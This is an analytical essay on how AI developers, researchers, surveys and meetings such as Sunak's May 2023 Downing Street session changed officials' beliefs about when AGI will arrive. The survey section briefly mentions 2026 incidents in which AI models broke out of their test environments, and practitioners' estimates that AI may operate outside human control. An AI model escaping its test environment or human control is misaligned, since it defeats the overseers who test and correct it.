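# How AI developers and researchers changed officials' beliefs about when AGI will arrive

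## What officials believed about AGI before ChatGPT and in 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any cognitive task about as well as a person. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all such tasks. Definitions of both vary, and someone with a less demanding definition of AGI will expect it sooner. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or ASI will arrive. Timelines are more useful when they attach probabilities to dates, because one person might say "AGI by 2032" to mean it is nearly certain by then, while another means it has about a 50% chance.

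Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most governments that mentioned AGI at all treated it as remote. By 2026 many officials expected it within years, and some had begun to plan for it. Much of the evidence they received in between came from outside researchers and from developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, but they also stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on what officials believe. It therefore matters how much independent analysis officials had, meaning evidence gathered and interpreted by people who neither work for a developer nor depend on a developer's account of the facts.

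### The baseline, 2016 to 2021

In 2016, officials from across the Obama administration concluded that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". Their report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, described general AI as a "notional" future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It attributed the forecast to the "private-sector expert community" and said the council's Committee on Technology agreed. So the US government was already taking its timeline from the private sector.

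In their cover letter of 12 October 2016, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed the broad intelligence of humans in the next 20 years.

The reasons were respectable ones. Decades of attempts to reach general AI by widening narrow systems had made little headway, and AI forecasters had a poor record. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay humans at chess within a decade, and it took 40 years. A review of 95 forecasts made between 1950 and 2012 found that most of them had general AI arriving within 20 years. But the National Science and Technology Council also had evidence for shorter timelines and printed it, mostly in places where few readers would look. A footnote gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to "centuries from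 now", and a later chapter cites a survey of AI researchers, half of whom gave AGI at least even odds by 2040. (That was 24 years off, so it is compatible with "at least decades", though only just.)

The council thought worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the right near-term measures were almost the same whether or not the worries were sound. It still wanted warning if AGI was approaching, and researchers at its workshops had suggested milestones that might show this. One was transfer learning, in which a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish would then quickly pick up Chinese-to-French translation, or writing poetry in Russian. ChatGPT could do all of those things on release, six years later. The council told its own AI subcommittee to monitor the field for such milestones, and it asked industry to keep the government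 informed, "including the likelihood of milestones being reached soon". It warned that progress would become harder to follow if competition made the commercial labs more secretive.

A committee of the House of Lords, Britain's upper chamber, reached a similar view in *AI in the UK* (2018). It heard 57 witnesses, received 223 written submissions and visited DeepMind in London. It found "little to no progress" towards AGI and covered only narrow AI in the rest of the report. The committee mentioned superintelligent machines in one sentence of the summary, where it judged the real opportunities and risks of AI to be "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It cited Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, on the lack of progress, so governments in those years were hearing about long timelines from academia as well as from companies.

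The British government broke slightly with this pattern before ChatGPT. Its *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, said the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously ("non-aligned" AI pursues aims that people did not intend). The strategy promised a cross-government process for assessing long-term AI safety, and work with defence, security agencies and leading researchers on preventing catastrophic risks. It gave no date for AGI, and a government can take a distant risk seriously, so the strategy is better evidence of concern than of a belief that AGI was near.

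### The 2026 survey of national security practitioners

The best measurement of officials' beliefs in 2026 is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports the answers of 111 people with experience in fields such as defence, intelligence, diplomacy and technology policy. The institute sent 350 invitations and collected responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026, shortly before the public learned of that summer's incidents, in which AI models broke out of their test environments. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of that group had worked in the Defense Department and a third in the Executive Office of the President.

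The survey used a demanding definition of "AGI-like" systems, "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains". Even so, 63% of the practitioners who responded expected such systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035, whereas Holdren and Smith had called them very unlikely before late 2036. The median best guess was 2032. The median for the step from AGI-like to ASI-like systems was 2038, though twenty respondents thought it would never happen.

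Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI. The headline percentages count best guesses, which are the 50% years. Someone in the 63% may therefore think AGI by 2032 is only as likely as not, and the figure is not the probability that AGI will arrive by then. Seventeen respondents gave years that were out of order, such as a 50% year earlier than their 10% year. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept the middle year from those answers and dropped the other two from their analysis of uncertainty. That is defensible, but the disorder suggests that a fair number of respondents were not used to putting probabilities on dates, and that the headline percentages are less reliable than they look.

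The median respondent put the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. This figure doesn't summarize the group very well, because the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

The larger problem is that the survey used a convenience sample, so its results don't show what the national security establishment as a whole believes. The institute recruited people through its professional networks and then through the first participants' suggestions. More than 93% of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. If all 111 answered the timeline question, 63% comes to about 70 people, or a fifth of those invited. The views about AGI of the 239 who never completed the survey are unknown, but they probably care about it less.

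The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also helped pay for the survey. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt that.

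The best evidence that the respondents are unusual comes from their own answers. Most of them expect AGI by the early 2030s, but they describe colleagues who do not act as if they expect it. When asked what the US national security community most misunderstands about AI, respondents most often named its speed. One wrote that the national security enterprise "does not yet feel the AGI", and another complained of "fighting the war of 2023 still".

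Many of them also thought that the government lacked the expertise to check what AI companies told it. One said it depended on industry voices and had "no independent capacity for evaluation". A minority did not consider AGI and ASI useful ideas for policy, and some of them accused companies of bending the definitions to attract investment.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters. They take this as a sign that AI's capabilities have advanced enough for quite different groups of people to notice. That may be right, but people who work on AI policy may instead have read the forecasts and repeated them. The agreement counts as confirmation only if the two groups reached their dates independently, and the overlap alone doesn't show whether they did.

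### The scan of Congress

In January 2026, a private individual spent a few hundred dollars using one language model to search for public statements on AI by every sitting member of Congress, and another to score how seriously each member took AGI. The second model rated about 20 members as taking it seriously, or roughly 4% of the 535 voting seats. They belonged to both parties, and the scores showed no obvious relation to ideology. For 151 members, or roughly 28%, the search found no substantial quotes about AI of any kind.

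These scores are a rough measure. Their creator spot-checked some and found them reasonable, but still called them noisy. The group of 20 includes Eric Burlison, a Republican representative from Missouri, because he said AI is likely to be among the century's most consequential technologies. Many people who have never thought about AGI would agree with that. The members' remarks rarely mention dates. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, is more specific about timing than most, saying that a more intelligent species will appear "in our lifetime".

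The gap between 80% of one group and 4% of the other is wide even allowing for the noise, and most of it probably comes from whom each exercise reached, and how. The survey's respondents were specialists who were promised confidentiality and asked directly which year they expected AGI to arrive. The scan covered only what elected generalists had chosen to say in public. A senator who privately expects AGI by 2030 but sees no electoral benefit in saying so would count as silent. The scan is also a few months older, which may have made some difference in a year like 2026. It can reasonably be treated as a rough lower bound on belief among US policymakers, though an imperfect one given Burlison, and the survey as close to an upper bound.

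There is little doubt about the direction of the shift, but its size is uncertain because neither the 2016 White House report nor the 2026 survey has an earlier round to compare with. The report was an agreed text that had passed through a committee, while the survey collected individuals' opinions in confidence. If someone had surveyed White House staff in the same way in 2016, a few might well have said 2030.

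### Voiced beliefs and planning assumptions

What officials say they expect can differ from their government's planning assumptions, which are the beliefs it acts on in its budgets, laws, staffing or strategy. In 2016 the two matched, because the White House thought AGI was decades away and made policy accordingly. By 2026 expectations and planning assumptions could differ within the same institution, as the survey's respondents complained.

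Beliefs about AGI made it into law with the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota and one of the 20 members the scan identified, proposed such a body on 31 July 2025 in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), under the name Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that when negotiators from the two chambers settled the annual defence bill that December, the committee's name no longer mentioned AGI, but AGI remained part of its job. The bill became law on 18 December 2025.

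Section 1535 of the act requires a committee of senior defence officials to forecast the development of AI, assess adversaries' progress, and plan for advanced systems such as AGI, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, add that the committee will draw up the department's policy for evaluating and governing such systems. The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, its members must meet every quarter, and Congress must receive a report by 31 January 2027, according to the summary in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

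Congress's order that the Pentagon study when AGI might arrive is a much bigger step than a senator speculating in an interview, because senior people have to spend time on it and produce something. But it doesn't show that lawmakers expect AGI soon, since one who saw a one-in-ten chance of it by 2035 could reasonably have voted for the order. Even the White House of 2016, which thought AGI was a long way off, wanted officials to watch for milestones and report on them. The instruction to plan for AGI itself is new. The law sets a deadline, but that doesn't prove that anyone has met it or that the meetings will change what the Pentagon buys.

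### Tracing a belief to its source

None of this evidence shows who persuaded whom. To credit a developer or researcher with changing an official's mind, one has to ask whether the belief changed at all, whether the developer or researcher reached the official before other sources did, and what else was happening at the time.

Showing that an official's belief changed requires dated statements from before and after the change, or the official's own account of it. Often there is only the later statement. An official who talks about AGI after meeting a developer may have asked for the meeting because they were already thinking about AGI.

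A channel is the route by which evidence reaches an official: a product they can try for themselves, a private meeting, testimony, an open letter, data, an essay, a scientific report or a government's own tests. Officials usually encounter several of these within a few months, and the one they mention afterwards is not necessarily the one that changed their beliefs. If a minister had been using ChatGPT since December and read a famous essay in June, the essay may only have given them words for what they already believed.

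Other events, such as a new model in the news, an election, a lobbying campaign or a scare about China, can also make it hard to tell what changed officials' beliefs. The steering committee is an example. The law is good evidence that Congress wanted the Pentagon to plan for AGI, but it doesn't show who convinced Rounds or his colleagues that AGI was worth planning for. Advocates were also paying attention to the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for safeguards on AI, included Section 1535 in its list *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. And because the committee must also assess adversaries' progress, a member of Congress with no view on when AGI will arrive could have supported it solely out of worry about China.

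## The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. By early May, the US president had tried ChatGPT, and the heads of four AI companies had been to the White House to discuss AI. The two releases may well have been what first changed officials' minds about AI, but in those months officials talked mostly about harms that AI could already cause, not about AGI.

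### Why a chatbot reached people whom research papers had not

A specialist could have learned most of what ChatGPT showed from GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in mid-2020. In January of that year, OpenAI's researchers had published evidence that language models improve predictably as they grow. They measured how badly models guess the next word of a text and found that each tenfold increase in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, cuts this error by about the same percentage. A company could therefore estimate how much a bigger model would reduce the error before paying to train it.

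Jeremy Andrews, who runs a technology company, argues in *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)* (2026) that this evidence was public for years while most of the industry dismissed it. Andrews is writing with hindsight, and he overstates the scaling results by calling them "mathematical proof". OpenAI's researchers had fitted curves to experiments, and nobody can tell from a model's error in predicting the next word which jobs it will be able to do. But his example of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, is a good one. In a 2019 email to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates, Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of Google's and OpenAI's work on language, and that he had since tried to replicate it and failed. If Microsoft's chief technology officer could dismiss the research, it is not surprising that legislators did too.

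ChatGPT also mattered because officials could try it themselves. OpenAI had at first offered GPT-3 only through a private programming interface, so an official who wanted to see it needed a technical person to set it up and probably to explain it. With ChatGPT, the same official could ask about a subject they knew well and judge the answer. Two months after its debut, the chatbot had more than 30 million users, according to a New York Times report cited by LexisNexis (2023), whereas Instagram had taken almost a year to reach 10 million. Even officials who never opened ChatGPT probably heard about it from people who had.

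Trying one model doesn't show a user how fast models are improving, though, and a timeline depends on that too. Users could compare GPT-4 with ChatGPT, but the release dates were misleading. Andrews notes that outside experts had begun testing GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Anyone who tried both on release would have seen a large improvement in fifteen weeks, which could have made progress look faster than it was. On the other hand, an official who tried ChatGPT in December and was unimpressed was judging a model that OpenAI had already surpassed.

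### What lawmakers and the White House said, January to May 2023

Two Democratic members of the House used ChatGPT in the last week of January 2023. One of them, Ted Lieu of California, is among three members of Congress with a computer science degree. He had just written in the New York Times that he was "enthralled" by AI and "freaked out" by unregulated AI. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2023), the risks he cited included self-driving vehicles and facial recognition. Neither has much to do with chatbots, and Lieu may well have worried about them for years. On 26 January he introduced a resolution saying that Congress should pay attention to AI. ChatGPT had written it from a two-sentence prompt, which his staff printed in *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

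The day before, Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts had read a short speech by ChatGPT on the House floor in support of a US-Israel AI centre. He had to refine his prompt several times to get it, according to *ChatGPT goes to Washington* (2023), on his website. The experience did not persuade him that AGI was close. He said in an interview before the speech that such models "are not intelligence in the way humans conceive of it", a remark his office quoted in *Rep. Jake Auchincloss uses ChatGPT artificial intelligence to write House speech* (2023). He described them as predicting the next word in a sentence.

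Few of their colleagues had followed by the spring. On 24 March, ten days after the release of GPT-4, LexisNexis still described Congress as "largely inactive on AI".

On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other senior officials, including the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. According to the White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* (2023), they discussed how open companies should be about their AI systems, how to test them, and how to protect them from attack. Harris and President Biden also raised "current and potential risks" to safety, national security, rights, privacy, jobs and democracy. The potential risks could include those from AGI, but the readout never mentions it. White House staff write readouts for the press, so the executives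 may have said more about future models in the meeting. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (2023), Harris warned that AI could increase threats to security, infringe civil rights and privacy, and erode trust in democracy.

Biden dropped in and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". He hoped they could "educate us" on what was most needed to protect society (Euronews, 2023). According to SecurityWeek, White House officials said the same day that he had tried ChatGPT, but they did not say what he thought of it. It is therefore unclear whether the chatbot or his staff alarmed him.

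"Educate us" is a striking thing for a president to say to companies that his government might regulate. Biden also met the developers first, in May, and Fortune (2023) reported in late June that he planned to meet eight experts from academia and advocacy groups. The White House described the May meeting as part of a longer effort that also involved researchers and civil rights organisations, and it had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In Britain, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met AI chief executives later in May.

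In these public statements from January to May 2023, officials said that AI mattered now, but none came close to saying that AGI would arrive within years. The releases may still have helped to shorten officials' timelines later. An official who thinks AI is a toy has no reason to ask when AGI will arrive, and by May probably few, if any, White House officials still thought that AI was a toy.

### Researchers changed their forecasts too

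AI researchers revised their views at around the same time as officials, which suggests that officials were not simply impressionable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. The main timeline question asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore whether anyone would deploy such machines and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

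The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. The forecast had been 2060 when the same question was asked fourteen months earlier, and 2061 in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a survey in late 2019, also gave 2060. Among the few respondents who had also taken the 2016 survey, the forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

The researchers who wrote the papers at these venues didn't change their beliefs as a group about when AGI would arrive until the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-3 and the scaling results therefore affected their views about as little as they affected governments' views. This weakens the explanation that officials were slow because they couldn't follow the research.

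How far the thirteen-year change can be trusted depends partly on who answered the surveys. According to AI Impacts, which ran them, this question received 1,714 answers in 2023, compared with 461 in 2022. The 2023 survey also drew on six venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. Only 15% of invited researchers took part, but Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague and paid respondents, which should have limited the tendency for people with strong views to reply more often.

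The wording of the question is a bigger problem. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and their combined 50% date was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years, and their combined 50% date was 34 years away. Nobody knows which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues gave the two equal weight. The 2026 survey of national security practitioners asked only for years, the wording that produced earlier dates among the researchers. This may explain some of the gap between the practitioners' median of 2032 and the researchers' 2047.

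Grace and colleagues also asked a separate group when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. That should be nearly the same event as machines outperforming people at every task, but the 50% date was 2116. This date had also moved earlier, from 2164. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that people report the date for tasks far more often than the one for occupations. An adviser who told a minister that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" was giving the earlier of the two dates.

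Grace and colleagues arrived at 2047 by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how the probability rises over time, then averaging the curves and taking the year in which the average reached 50%. This is not the same as the middle researcher's answer, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls 2047 the median estimate. Forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved far less than the headline forecast. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 had forecasts that moved earlier and 11 had forecasts that moved later, with an average shift of one year. Most of the tasks were already expected within about ten years, so their forecasts had less room to move, but researchers do seem to have changed their minds more about the distant, vague milestone than about concrete ones.

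All of this makes the exact date doubtful. The change between rounds is more reliable, because the questions stayed almost the same and the dates for both tasks and occupations moved earlier.

The most likely explanation is that researchers and officials saw the same models and both revised their views, but this is an inference. By October 2023 the researchers had also seen a year of headlines, two widely signed open letters about AI's risks and the first moves by governments to regulate it, and some may have been reacting to those. A survey from January 2023 would have helped to separate the effect of the models from the effect of these events, but Grace's team didn't run one.

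Even if both shifts had the same cause, the researchers' shift can't explain what officials came to believe by 2026, because their estimate of 2047 was still 24 years away in 2023.

Newer figures don't close the gap. Katja Grace, who leads the series, ran another round in 2024, but her *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a different panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, expected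 this by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, said 2047.

These dates aren't comparable with the 2023 ones, since the panel and the definition differ, and waiting for most of a panel to agree could add years. But they count against the suggestion by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that national security practitioners have much the same timelines as professional forecasters, because at least one group of very good forecasters expected AGI about fifteen years later. That group may have been too cautious. The panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure.

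### The limits of personal use as evidence

People who try a model can judge it partly independently of its developer, because they can check its answers against what they already know. But they may choose tasks that are poor tests of what it can do. Trying a model can also lower expectations, as it did for one staffer who found ChatGPT useful only for recipes. Auchincloss needed several attempts to get a two-paragraph speech, and giving up after the first would have been natural.

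*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by Anthropic in which 26% of US adults who use AI at work said that it had let them do a task in a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of the company's own staff. Among the staff, 91% thought that AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The comparison doesn't establish that skilled use of AI changed the staff's expectations, because people who expect a lot of AI are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and the staff have a financial interest in its success.

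American policymakers now use AI routinely. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that this puts AI on a par with experts and web searches as a source. Six in ten use it at least once a day, most often for background research (42%) or for writing and editing statements, memos and reports (40%). Developers' products therefore now help shape officials' views, possibly including their views about AI, although Penta's published figures don't cover that.

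Everyday use of AI does not seem to be enough to convince people that AGI is near. If it were, the scan of Congress should have found far more than 4% of members taking the prospect seriously, though Penta's sample also includes staff and agency officials. A rough comparison by party also supports this. Republican policymakers are more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% to 57%), but the scan showed no obvious party divide on AGI.

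## The Downing Street meeting of May 2023

On the evening of 24 May 2023, Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. Altman and Amodei had attended a meeting at the White House less than three weeks earlier, and the official summary of that meeting mentioned only "current and potential risks". The British statement listed "existential threats" among the topics discussed. Over the next four weeks, Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety and a promise of early access to the three companies' models. He also put an investor who had just written about the dangers of "God-like AI" in charge of a £100 million taskforce.

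The meeting is probably the clearest case of developers privately briefing a head of government shortly before his policy changed. It is less informative about timelines, because neither of the two main accounts includes anything about when AGI might arrive.

### The official statement and TIME's account

According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement that came out the same day, the technology secretary, Chloe Smith, was also there. Sunak told the executives that AI was "the defining technology of our time" and that its success depended on having the right guardrails. He said that regulation would have to keep pace with it, and that Britain was well placed to lead international talks on safety. The executives agreed to work with the government's Foundation Model Taskforce. (Foundation models are general-purpose systems such as the ones behind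 ChatGPT.)

The drafters attributed all of those views to Sunak. On existential threats, they wrote only that he and the executives had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", although they could have written that he considered AI such a threat. A government can approve that wording without believing that AI might kill everyone, let alone soon. The statement doesn't mention AGI or give any dates.

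TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fuller account. Sunak and his officials met the executives and some of their advisers in the cabinet room, where they talked politely about what AI could do for the British economy. Then Sunak surprised his visitors by saying that he wanted to talk about the risks. If this account is right, he was already worried before the meeting, and the developers didn't have to raise extreme risks themselves.

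Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that Sunak asked why the executives had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. That sounds like the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, but the Center released it on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The executives may have signed it in advance, and someone may have shown Sunak the text. Or the two people may have merged two conversations, since TIME published their recollections some twenty months later. It is easier to believe that Sunak was interested in the risks generally than that he asked this exact question.

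It is also unclear who proposed the summit. According to TIME, Sunak invited the executives to an event that Britain was already planning. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), says the executives argued for a British-led summit when they met Sunak that month. These accounts could both be true if the plan was still half-formed. The House of Lords committee had already suggested a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI in 2018.

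The joint statement doesn't mention early access to models either, although TIME reports that Sunak got each executive to agree to provide it at the meeting. He announced the promise on 12 June, in a speech at a technology conference. By then the companies had negotiated the phrase "early or priority access" with Downing Street, but nobody had settled what it meant.

### British policy before and after

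In its white paper of March 2023, the government put growth first. Existing regulators would govern the uses of AI, not the technology itself. Ritchie and colleagues quote the white paper's judgement that specific rules for foundation models would be "premature", though ministers promised to give such models careful attention.

The government announced the £100 million taskforce on 24 April, a month before the meeting, so the developers can't take credit for the money. The law firm Akin Gump, in *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), described the taskforce's job as developing "safe and reliable" models to rival ChatGPT and give Britain "sovereign" capabilities. Its main purpose changed after the meeting. On 18 June, Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*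 named safety research as a key focus for the months before the summit. Hogarth went further in a Twitter thread quoted in a forum post, *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*: "We have £100m to spend on AI safety".

The change was partial. Safety had been part of the taskforce's brief from the start, and Smith still talked in June about using AI "to deliver growth". Although concern about advanced AI now shaped the government's plans for spending and staffing, it kept its light touch on regulation. In October, Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and when the summit took place in November, his AI minister said that no AI bill was planned for the next session of Parliament, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023).

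### Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford

Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. His Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023), appeared in mid-April, about nine weeks before his appointment. He used "God-like AI" to replace the term AGI, but he meant something well beyond what most people mean by AGI: a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it.

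The essay was more cautious about timing than its title suggested. Hogarth recalled asking a machine-learning researcher when AGI might arrive and hearing that it could be "from now onwards". Al-Sibai's *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God* quotes him as adding that this was not a universal view, that "estimates range from a decade to half a century or more", and that the date was exceptionally hard to predict.

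To get better evidence, Hogarth also recommended that governments hold hearings and question AI leaders under oath about their timelines for God-like AGI. He said governments should demand a complete record of the security problems that companies had found in their models, and bring in independent experts to cross-examine the companies. Sunak's meeting, by contrast, was private and friendly, no one was under oath, and neither account of it mentions an outside expert. Hogarth also predicted that only a catastrophe would wake governments up. That looked too pessimistic by June, when the British government hired him.

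Matt Clifford, who runs the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, was one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, and TIME credits him with leading the negotiations there. He explained the government's reasoning to MPs the week after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Clifford called the summer of 2023 "the calm before the storm". He thought the risk from existing models was relatively low, but expected companies to release models in 2024 that had taken 10 to 100 times the investment of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. The new models would probably be more capable, but not even their developers could predict how.

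This argument is more useful than a warning about extinction because it includes numbers that someone could check within a year or so. But it is a forecast about spending, and Clifford didn't say when AGI would arrive.

The numbers weren't wholly independent of the developers. One was a rumour about OpenAI's costs, and the other probably drew on what companies were telling investors and officials about their plans. But outside data gave the second some support. Ritchie and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for the most capable models grew about fourfold each year. That is a factor of 16 over two years, near the bottom of Clifford's range, although computation and money don't grow at quite the same rate.

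### What else had reached Downing Street

Some British officials already took existential risk seriously before the three executives met in the cabinet room, according to Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who had advised Downing Street. On 13 May, eleven days before the meeting, LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023) reported his complaint that ministers favoured a light touch even though civil servants had warned that AI could create an existential threat. Concern about AGI was also part of official policy, since the National AI Strategy of 2021 had promised work on its long-term risks.

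There was also pressure from outside. In late March, an open letter signed by Russell and Hogarth, among others, had called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited it in the Commons on 17 April and argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born pioneer of the field, left Google at the start of May to talk freely about the dangers. On the evening of the meeting, Blewett (2023) wrote in *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears* that Sunak "has been hardening his tone towards AI", which implies that he had begun to do so before the executives arrived.

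Sunak didn't distinguish between these influences when he explained his thinking. In his speech of 12 June, he said that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about risks up to "the most extreme risks of all". "Pioneers" fits Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, but it fits Hinton at least as well, and all four had already signed the extinction statement.

It seems likely that Sunak would have worried about AI without the meeting, but much less likely that he would have obtained early access to the models without it or something like it. The companies owned the models, and no British law required them to give the government access. The meeting may also have made the summit easier to arrange, because a prime minister inviting foreign leaders to discuss AI safety needed the leading developers to attend. On this reading, the executives affected the government's options more than Sunak's beliefs.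 This is an inference from the order of events, and minutes of the meeting, if they exist, might contradict it.

There is also no sign that the executives brought much evidence that an outsider could examine. Neither account mentions test results, internal forecasts or data on the pace of progress. The briefing was presumably persuasive because of who gave it, since companies rarely tell a prime minister that their own product might be catastrophic. That is a reason to listen to them, but it doesn't let officials check whether they are right.

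### The Bletchley summit

In a speech on 26 October, published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (UK government, 2023), Sunak announced that the government was publishing its own analysis of the risks of AI, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He put the gravest dangers among the "most unlikely but extreme cases". The speech is better evidence of what he believed than the joint statement in May, and it suggests that he thought the extreme risks were improbable but worth preparing for. He also said that the only people testing frontier models, the most capable ones, were the companies that made them, and that Britain should not rely on those companies "marking their own homework".

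The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Ministers commissioned a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release. Clifford told MPs that in the summer his team would probably have settled for getting AI safety onto the international agenda.

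How far the summit committed anyone to a view about AGI is open to interpretation. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls it unique in taking seriously, "at least implicitly", the idea that companies might succeed in building AGI. RUSI is right to qualify the claim. Hassabis had backed Sunak's focus by saying that nobody should wait "till the eve of AGI" to discuss its risks, as ITPro Today reported, but that is sensible advice on any timeline. Not everyone in government sounded alarmed, either. On the eve of the summit, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told guests at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's benefits. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, quotes her worrying about what would happen "if we actually terrify people too much".

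### The complaint of capture

Critics saw the same events as the work of a small network close to the developers. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) pointed out that Clifford was on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, whose investors included Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders. Byline Times (2023) objected to the role of Paul Christiano, a taskforce member who had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and supported effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI. His research organisation was one of the government's partners for the summit. Hogarth said he held a small stake in Anthropic. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Perrigo that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation".

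Several of the people interpreting the developers' claims for Sunak were connected to the developers and so not independent of them, but these ties did not necessarily make them advocates for the companies. Hogarth agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models, and his essay had called for significant regulation and for turning the leading labs into something like CERN, the intergovernmental physics laboratory. A company seems unlikely to lobby for that. The agenda was also not limited to the network's concerns, since Kak thought that the organisers had broadened it late on to include nearer-term harms, and welcomed the change.

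A stronger version of the complaint is that the companies made only voluntary promises and faced no new law. That outcome suited them, but it also suited a Conservative government that had already opposed early regulation in March, so capture isn't needed to explain it.

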